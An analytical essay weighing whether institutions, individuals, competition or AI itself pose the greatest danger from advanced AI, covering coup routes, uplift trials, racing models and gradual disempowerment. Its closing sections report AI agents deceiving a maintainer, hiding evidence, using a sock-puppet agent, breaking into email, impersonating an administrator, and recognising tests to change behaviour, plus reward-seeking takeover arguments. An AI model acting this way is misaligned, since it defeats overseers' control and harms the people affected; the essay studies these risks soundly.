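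Kastner states the four assumptions behind the plot: developers can give AI the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has, one company has a commanding lead, and its chief executive is hungry for power. Kastner admits that the first two are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how a developer could be sure of having given it the intended ones.

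A chief executive plotting to seize power could not tell an AI that is secretly loyal to him from one that is using him and will discard him later. He would have to stake everything on its loyalty, and AI Futures Project suggests that this might deter people from trying. Gunitsky opens with a fable by Stanisław Lem that makes a similar point. A suspicious king has himself extended into every corner of his capital until nobody is left to betray him, and then he falls asleep and his own dreams conspire against him. Still, people have started plenty of coups on bad information, and an ambitious person might well believe an AI that promised to be loyal.

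### Heads of government and heads of companies

A head of government already has most of what a coup requires. The army and police take the government's orders, the public is used to obeying it, and the law lets it compel companies to act. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a guide from a careers-advice charity, adds that a political leader, elected or not, could use better surveillance and law enforcement to subdue the opposition gradually.

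The head of an AI company has no army but controls how the company trains its models and who may use the best ones, and few politicians would know how to check either. Companies are also much smaller than the United States economically. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the American economy makes up about a quarter of the world's output, whereas no company earns as much as 1% of it.

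Governments know they have the upper hand, and some officials say so. In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Emil Michael, a senior American defence official, promised to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not work with the government. An older precedent is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He lost his security clearance after he began to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons and the government no longer needed him.

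Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes two ways a company might gain power over a government. If only AI can defend a country against AI, the army and the police may come to depend on whichever company has the best model. If that model obeys the company's chief executive, the government will in effect have filled its ranks with double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the American armed forces. A reader replied that governments would more probably nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, before this could happen, but did not find that reassuring because the executive branch would then decide whom the AI obeys.

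A ruler and a company head could also help each other seize power. A president who wants to stay in office forever may lack the technical means, and a chief executive who has them could provide them in return for soldiers and legal authority. Each is also the person best able to stop the other, and an alliance would remove that check.

### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post from 26 November 2026 that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, estimates how likely these routes are. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on someone solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions are met would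 get between 11% and 12%, plus whatever chance they see of the same outcome without both conditions.

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government as a partner add up to only about 8%. nonplus's main explanation for the gap is that the company's own government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. But the 8% understates how much company heads matter, since one of the two largest routes needs a company as a partner.

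These figures are one person's estimates. nonplus describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can show whether the guesses are consistent, but it can't make them more accurate. The ranges are wide, so the difference between 23% and, say, 15% means little. The ordering deserves more weight because it comes with a reason that people can check. The gap between rulers and company heads should shrink if AI companies become able to hide their progress from governments, or if governments become unable to manage without those companies.

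Kastner's colleagues at AI Futures Project guessed that, if AI itself does not take over, the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, and higher if a small group counts as well. The 8% falls inside that range, but the two estimates concern different events under different conditions. They are also not independent, since Kastner drew heavily on the Forethought report and thanks all three of its authors for feedback, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

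A reader of the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* thought the plot much less promising. The reader doubted that subtle manipulation, such as a tilted social media feed, could make a chief executive more than ten times as likely to become dictator. If the chance were one in a thousand, to take an invented figure, a tenfold increase would raise it to only one in a hundred. The reader had low confidence in this view because it depends on how easily a clever AI system could shift the politics of a large country, which nobody has measured.

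### Would rivals, physics or people get in the way?

Companies copy one another quickly, and someone plotting to seize power has no decisive advantage if rivals have equally good AI. Cotra agrees that the leading companies have been within a few months of each other, but replies that a few months could matter far more once AI does the research. If AI made progress ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Research may not speed up that much, and Kastner concedes that a takeover becomes harder if several companies stay close together.

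The objection is much weaker when applied to heads of government. A president who controls an automated army only needs better AI than the citizens who might resist, not better AI than every company in the world. *Extreme power concentration* notes that automation shifts power even when nobody has a commanding lead. Rivalry between AI companies would therefore protect people better from a company's chief executive than from their own ruler.

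Factories, robots and weapons take time to build, however fast the AI is. Amodei's own definition of powerful AI allows that it may have to wait for the machines and software it works with. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, considers seizing hard power much harder than many people suggest, though the essay is about rogue AI, not human plotters. Human plotters may have an easier task, because most coups take over an existing army instead of building a new one. The chief executive in Kastner's story waits for the Pentagon to order weapons rather than making any in secret.

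People who make that reply have to accept that if the plotter has to wait for the armed forces to automate, the date of the danger depends more on generals and budgets than on how capable the AI is. As long as a coup needs human soldiers, they can refuse to take part. The physical objection works best against Cotra's other scenario, in which a company develops its own advanced weapons, because the company would have to build and test them in a country whose government could send inspectors or troops.

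People may resist in other ways. Employees can talk to journalists, judges can forbid certain actions, and crowds can protest. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a Carnegie Endowment publication, accepts that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but notes that it also helps activists organize and makes corruption harder to hide. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI is not a complete solution for repression and has weaknesses of its own.

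Davidson and colleagues would answer that most of this resistance works through people whom AI could replace. A court order has force because officials and police officers carry it out, and a strike works because nobody else can do the job. An organised opposition with good AI tools might expose a ruler's crimes and still have no way to make the army stop obeying. This answer is sound for a fully automated state, which no country has. It is weaker for the years before that, when a ruler still needs the people the plan would make unnecessary, and some of them will realise this.

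Kastner believes that a government that took the danger seriously could prevent a company insider from planting secret loyalties in an AI, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. But the government would be guarding only against company heads, not rulers. It is less clear who would inspect an AI that a president orders for the president's own use.

### One person inside an institution

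Counting any of this as a danger from institutions may seem odd, because the villain in Kastner's story is one man, who deceives his company as thoroughly as he deceives everyone else. *Collective selfishness* is the wrong term for what he does, since OpenBrain's shareholders, staff and customers gain nothing from his rule that they could not have had without it.

A ruler or company head who wants to seize power is dangerous because of his position. A private citizen with the same ambitions would have no datacentre, administrative permissions or obedient employees. The motive for such a coup is personal, but carrying it out takes an institution's resources, and the institution's structure determines how much of them one person can control. Jackson (2026), in *A New Economy?*, contrasts the bureaucratic conglomerates of the post-war decades, run by expert managers, with companies such as Meta,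 Tesla and OpenAI, which look more like personal fiefdoms. If that description is fair, some of the companies closest to powerful AI are also among the easiest for one person to capture.

OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit partly to reduce the risk of a dictatorship built on AI. In an email that later came out in court, Ilya Sutskever warned against a structure that would let the email's recipient choose to become a dictator, when other structures would prevent this.

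Leaders who might use AI to seize power fit neither the institutions nor the individuals in the expected-harm formula. Like great institutions, they are few, and they could do as much damage as a state and make it permanent. But the chance that one of them tries depends on one person's character, as with a lone attacker. A fine may discourage a company from harming outsiders for profit, but it would do little to deter a chief executive who planned to take over the country, because the shareholders would pay it and he would already be betraying them.

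## The view that individuals and small groups are the greater danger

People who see individuals as the greater danger usually start from how much an attacker has to lose. Someone who wants to kill as many strangers as possible, and expects to die in the attempt, has nothing that a threat could take away. A chief executive who plots a coup could lose a fortune and a career if it fails. A state that released a deadly virus would probably infect its own citizens, and its enemies could retaliate if they traced the attack. A company has assets that courts can seize and managers who can go to prison. States and companies do take terrible risks, but they can be deterred because they generally want to survive.

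Powerful institutions are also far fewer than individuals. Spies and diplomats can monitor the handful of states with dangerous weapons programmes, but nobody can monitor eight billion people. If one person in ten million wanted mass death, to take an invented figure, there would be about 800 such people, and the police would not know who most of them were. Nick Bostrom calls people like this the "apocalyptic residual". So far they have rarely had the means. Kallenborn and Ackerman found no group with both the wish and the ability, but that is reassuring only while the means stay scarce.

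### Easy nukes

A real nuclear bomb needs material that takes a large industrial effort to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might have banned research in nuclear physics, but they could hardly have rid the world of glass, metal and electricity. In one of Bostrom's endings, societies split into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb from the ruins. Humanity was lucky that real bombs are difficult to build, since physicists did not choose to make them so.

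Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been good for humanity or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued advances in technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, governments cannot reliably stop everyone who plans a forbidden act, no world authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any outcome will appeal to at least a few of them.

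Bostrom does not set out to prove the hypothesis, which also covers dangers from institutions, such as weapons that reward whichever state strikes first and profitable processes whose externalities ruin the world. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups, and a thought experiment can't settle that question. The nearest real candidate for an easy nuke is a virus, because it copies itself and so the attacker doesn't need an arsenal. One of Bostrom's examples is home biotechnology that would let anyone with basic training in biology kill millions.

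### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning individuals can also cause a disaster. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and could each take some risky step alone. If each follows their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group, which they call the *unilateralist's curse*.

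Suppose that 100 laboratories could each publish a dangerous discovery, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory judges the matter independently and has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. One wrong judgment is enough to make the discovery public, even though the typical laboratory is very reliable. The chance that all 100 hold back is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 63%. With 500 laboratories, it is over 99%.

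Making each actor more careful is a hard way to achieve safety. By the same calculation, 100 laboratories would each need an error rate of about one in ten thousand to bring the chance of publication down to 1%. Changing the rule for publication helps more. If at least two laboratories had to agree, the chance would fall from 63% to 26%, and if a majority had to agree, it would be practically zero.

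The laboratories in this example never talk to one another, but real scientists do, and one who notices that 99 competent colleagues have kept quiet has good reason to reconsider. A general habit of deferring to the group would have drawbacks too, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against it. When any one of many people can reveal a secret, dangerous knowledge is likely to leak, but a coup is also hard to hide. A rule against acting alone would restrain whistleblowers as well as reckless scientists, so it makes most sense for steps that nobody can undo.

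### What held earlier attackers back

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end. It had thousands of followers, plenty of money and several trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons and released the material in and around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. Its anthrax was a strain used for animal vaccines. The sect's chemical weapons were deadlier, and in March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

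Aum had the will and the money, and for years the police mostly left it alone. But it lacked skill in biology, including the ability to work out why its attempts were failing. This history most worries people who fear AI in the hands of small groups, because a chatbot offers patient technical advice. However, Aum's biological attempts still failed even though it had a payroll, property and laboratories, which made it closer to a small company than to a man in a garage.

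The anthrax letters of 2001 show a different limit. Somebody posted spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. In 2010 the US Justice Department closed the case and named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, as the sole attacker. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

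If the official finding is right, one man did what a rich sect could not because he had decades of training and worked where the material was kept. That supports the fear of individuals, but a government institution gave him the skill and the access. The worst case would be a group with Aum's aims and an insider's knowledge. Researchers can measure whether AI can provide that knowledge.

### Uplift in biology

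*Uplift* is how much using AI increases someone's ability to do a harmful task. The best way to measure it is to give AI to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare how well the two halves perform. Researchers test them on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

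So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

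The difference is much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. That is about three and a half times as many correct answers; the study's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio. On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, the novices with AI beat the experts. The AI models often did better still by themselves. None of the tasks involved laboratory work, and ten of the participants did all of the written ones.

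The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes similar work in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The report doesn't give the number of participants alongside this result. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That finding fits poorly with the trial by Hong and colleagues.

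*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The laboratory result should count for more in judging the danger, because Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step limits an attacker the most. If physical work is the hardest step, better plans will help only a little.

Still, the models in these trials are more than a year old. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it could not say with confidence whether its Claude Mythos 5.1 would significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, so it takes precautions as if the model would. The biologists on its test panel gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. When some of Anthropic's science fellows used it to plan an attack with a new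 or enhanced agent, reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. The model also made errors that experts caught but others carried forward. The panels were small, and their ratings are opinions rather than measured differences between people with and without AI.

Even a large uplift among novices would not raise the overall danger in proportion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. One reason may be that novices account for only part of that chance.

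### Uplift in cyberattack

Computer crime needs no laboratory, so an attacker with good advice faces fewer obstacles. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run for the British government between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people of varying skill attempted three simulated attacks, and half of them had access to AI. Most of the differences between the two groups were too small to be statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical people. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

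That result went out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs by itself, on the same challenges. Running on models available in April 2026, it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person in charge needed no knowledge of hacking and did little except restart stuck processes, so "uplift" is an odd word for what the agent provided. The test had no control group, and nobody was defending the target computers.

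Human skill still had some value in a more realistic network. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 40 penetration testers, people who break into an organisation's computers with its permission to find weaknesses. They paired the testers by experience and gave one in each pair an AI agent. In eight hours, the testers with AI scored 66 points on average and the others 27. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI got into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The same AI working alone scored 76 but never got into the internal network, and a tester without AI had the highest score, 158.

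Yu and colleagues also found that 15 of the 20 testers with AI went outside the area they had permission to attack at least once, compared with two of those without it. None of them was there to do harm. If ordinary professionals overstep this often when an AI does the work, carelessness may be as much of a problem as malice.

All three studies measured only the attackers. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be strengthening defenders. Software is unusually easy to repair, since a website owner can install a fix in minutes. This is less reassuring about biology, where a new vaccine has to be given to people one at a time.

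### Restricting access and watching everyone

If individuals are the main danger, the obvious remedy is to keep the most dangerous tools away from most of them, as Anthropic already does with its strongest models. The evidence on such barriers is mixed. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, refusals slowed half of the people with AI. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, though for two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to get round as the other. A company's filters also have no effect on an open-weight model running on someone else's machine.

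Bostrom therefore considers a stronger remedy, policing that stops nearly every attacker before the attack. If 800 would-be mass killers had the means, a force that stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom sketches a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer when someone seems to be making a weapon. Such policing would also require some form of global governance, because a single country without it could shelter the attackers.

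Anyone who mainly fears institutions would see this as the disaster itself. Gunitsky's autocrat wants software to watch officials and generals, and the freedom tag would extend that surveillance to everyone. A government with access to the recordings would hear of every strike, leak and opposition meeting while people were still planning it. In the expected-harm formula, the tag lowers the killers' chance of success but raises the chance that a state does something terrible and permanent.

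Bostrom accepts much of this. He does not recommend building the panopticon now, and he warns that a system that could support totalitarian rule is a risk even if its builders never mean to use it that way. He thinks careful design could reduce the risk. For example, several independent bodies might each have to agree before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed for their task. His main point is that if someone draws a black ball of the easy-nukes kind, a world without very effective policing probably won't survive it.

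Hanson replies that relying heavily on governance has serious downsides. The economist Bryan Caplan had already described one of them in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian states have tended to end when they lost a war or a new leader loosened control, and richer, freer neighbours undermined them in the meantime. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours to defeat or undermine it. Bostrom's safeguards also depend on the separation between the bodies that hold the keys. A ruler who could appoint the heads of all of them, or who had planted a secret loyalty in the software that interprets the recordings, would control the whole system and could easily find the people most likely to object.

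While the means of mass killing remain scarce, a government can guard the laboratories, the suppliers of biological materials and the strongest AI models instead of watching the whole population. If the Justice Department was right about the anthrax letters, closer supervision of one army laboratory would have done more good than making every American wear a camera. Watching everyone would only become necessary if a deadly virus were nearly as easy to make as Bostrom's imaginary bomb, and in the summer of 2025 about 95% of novices with AI couldn't complete even the harmless version of the work.

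## The view that competition or AI itself is the greater danger

Some researchers think competition is a greater threat than any particular kind of human actor, because it can make a well-meaning company or government behave as badly as a selfish one. Others think the main threat is AI systems that would take power from all people and institutions, including whoever built them.

### Two developers

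Suppose two companies are developing the same powerful AI. Each can take care, or it can race by skipping safety work to finish sooner. The table shows one company's payoffs, using invented numbers, and the rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

If the rival is careful, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful, because racing lets it finish first. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful, because racing at least lets it keep up. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't require greed, since the payoffs would be the same if a company wanted the money for cancer research or sincerely believed that its rival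 would misuse the technology.

Now suppose that racing brings a penalty of 2. A company that races gets 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a racing one, while a careful company still gets 3 and 1. Being careful is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither company races and neither is penalized. Any penalty above 1 would work if racers were certain to receive it, because without a penalty racing gains a company only 1 whatever its rival does. If inspectors caught only 40% of racers, a penalty of 2 would average 0.8 per racer, and racing would still be the better choice. An enforceable agreement between the rivals would have the same effect as a fine.

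Companies that expect to compete again may cooperate even without an outside penalty, because each can punish the other in the next round. This does little to encourage cooperation if the first to finish wins so much that they never compete again.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this winner-takes-all case with any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

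A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

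s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. They therefore take fewer precautions as their number or enmity grows. They also take fewer when µ is low, because cutting corners then matters more than skill.

The less obvious result concerns information. With µ set at 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
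|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has reason to skip precautions to catch up, and a leader who can see a rival close behind has reason to skip them to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams skip precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

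These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, that a disaster is equally bad for everybody, and that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. Their model also has no regulator and no customers who avoid careless developers. Its findings about what raises or lowers the risk are more believable than the exact numbers, but acting on them could create other dangers. For example, merging the teams would end the race, but it would also leave one organisation with all the best AI, which could help someone planning a coup.

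Secrecy about capability makes developers more careful in one model, but it could also make governments more willing to go to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers a race between the United States and China that could end with either country falling behind, a war, or both losing control of the AI. Because AI is harder to count than missiles, both governments might enter a war expecting to win it.

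Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States and China are both racing. An American congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, but China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, such a programme could start the race that the United States fears losing.

### Gradual disempowerment

Competition can also take power from people bit by bit, which Kulveit and colleagues called *gradual disempowerment* in January 2025. People steer economies, states and cultures deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting. But institutions have also served people because they could not run without them, and AI weakens that need everywhere at once.

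Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer also earns money by doing useful work. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A company that kept people in charge out of loyalty would lose business to one that didn't. Companies deciding whether to keep their staff would face the same incentives as the developers in the two-developer table deciding whether to be careful.

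The state also needs people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Culture has depended on people too, because beliefs that badly harmed their followers tended to die out when their communities failed. An ideology that AI systems wrote, spread and discussed among themselves could do far more harm, since it would not need living followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread between the economy and the state, so a healthy one may not rescue the other. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and the resulting laws and attitudes help them automate more. People might at first stay comfortable, and even grow richer, while losing influence. Later, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

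### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike that halved those taxes would cost it 40% of its revenue. A school reform that cost 5 a year and eventually raised earnings by a tenth would bring in an extra 8 a year in taxes, so even a finance minister who cared only about revenue would fund it.

Then AI takes over most of the work. Revenue doubles to 200, with 190 from taxes on AI companies' profits and 10 from everybody else. The same strike now costs 2.5% of revenue. The school reform still costs 5 but brings in 1.

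The government could easily afford to be generous, and at first it probably would be. If it paid everyone a monthly income to replace lost wages, most people would rely on the state for food and rent just as they lost their power over it. A later government that wanted to cut the payments or postpone an election would have little to fear from a strike, and even less if AI had replaced much of the police. But it would have to stay on good terms with the few companies that supplied 95% of its money.

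Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to oil-rich *rentier states*, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because Norway has remained a democracy since it found oil, so a government can have a rich source of income without abandoning its citizens. But Norway also taxes its people heavily and needs them as nurses, soldiers and officials. No government has yet stopped needing its people in all of these ways, so we don't know how one would treat them.

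The problem in this example has no easy solution. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, taxing AI revenue and giving the money to people, but this is also what makes the state independent of its taxpayers. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but a country that did this alone might fall behind its rivals. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

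### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, doubts that this process would disempower everyone. He argues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people who own shares and land would still own them after wages disappeared. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Wealth would become extremely concentrated, but some people would still be in charge.

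Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of America, China and the top AI companies would lose power this way. There are only a few dozen of them, so they could coordinate, and honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger. He guesses that if AI systems are well aligned, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

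Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is worth little unless the state enforces it, and the state is one of the institutions in doubt. Today a person who loses their savings can still work, but they couldn't do so for a living if wages no longer existed. People can also keep formal power after losing control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the king has no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, an AI system that worked for a ministry might pursue the ministry's interests while the minister kept only formal authority. The comparison with the king is imperfect, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution and knew they were losing it.

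A slow loss of influence should give people time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, as though society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. People also act on what they expect. A healthy bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Fear of what AI might do could similarly cause mass movements and political conflict before AI had made anyone powerless, which might slow or reverse its adoption.

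Resistance is more likely to work before automation than after it. In the tax example, strikers could cut the government's revenue by 40% before automation but by hardly anything afterwards. People therefore have the most power to object early on, when they have little reason to because the change still looks like higher growth and better services.

If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment usually ends with a few owners and officials in control, so it is another way for institutions to become dangerous. A law against conspiracy would not stop it, since every company and ministry involved could be acting legally.

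### AI that takes power for itself

Paul Christiano helped invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He has led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals would run the world, and that a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could defeat the American armed forces. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

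In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel a few days later, Christiano put the risk at around 10% for the coming year, and higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

His reason is the way companies train AI. They score a model's work, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. An honest solution scores well, but so does a bad one that looks good to the grader. Models therefore learn to get high scores, which is not quite the same as learning to help people, and more capable models find more ways to fool the grader. *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026) explains how this could lead to a takeover. A system that maximises its long-term reward has an incentive to take complete control of that reward if it can confidently do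 so, which means stopping people from interfering.

Christiano's example comes from a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran earlier in 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts how an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email.

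This is good evidence that a capable model may deceive people to finish a job. It is weaker evidence that such a model would want to rule anyone, and people did find out what it had done. Still, good behaviour in tests is not very reassuring. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's point that AI systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour to suit it.

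In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Christiano's percentages are expert judgements about something that has never happened, but even 5% a year would be an enormous risk, since a takeover could kill many people and would end human self-government.

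These figures aren't directly comparable with nonplus's 23% chance of control by a tiny group, because that estimate assumes someone has solved the alignment problem. Christiano mostly worries that nobody will solve it in time.

### Is blaming companies a distraction?

People who expect AI to take over may see little point in arguing about which humans are most selfish. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. On this view, replacing a greedy company with a charity or an elected government would not save anyone if the new owner used the same methods. Some measures against corporate power could even backfire. For instance, breaking up a leading AI company would add teams to the race to build superintelligence.

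Suspicion of companies and governments could also help a hostile AI. Christiano expects such a system to recruit human allies and set people against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI, a government abusing AI or a technology company was causing the trouble. People certain that the government was the real danger might then defend the AI.

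Others answer that companies build AI, choose to train it for high scores, and choose when to release it. Cohen lists several safer ways to train AI: make it assume the worst when it is uncertain, have it imitate people, or limit it to short-term rewards. All of them seem to make the system less capable, so a company that adopted one would fall behind if its rivals didn't. Cohen therefore thinks international coordination will be necessary.

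The word "rogue" can also hide what companies did. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. They impersonated an administrator by replacing one letter of the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. The agents' behaviour was a failure of alignment, but OpenAI, which had a reputation to protect, decided to delay telling the public.

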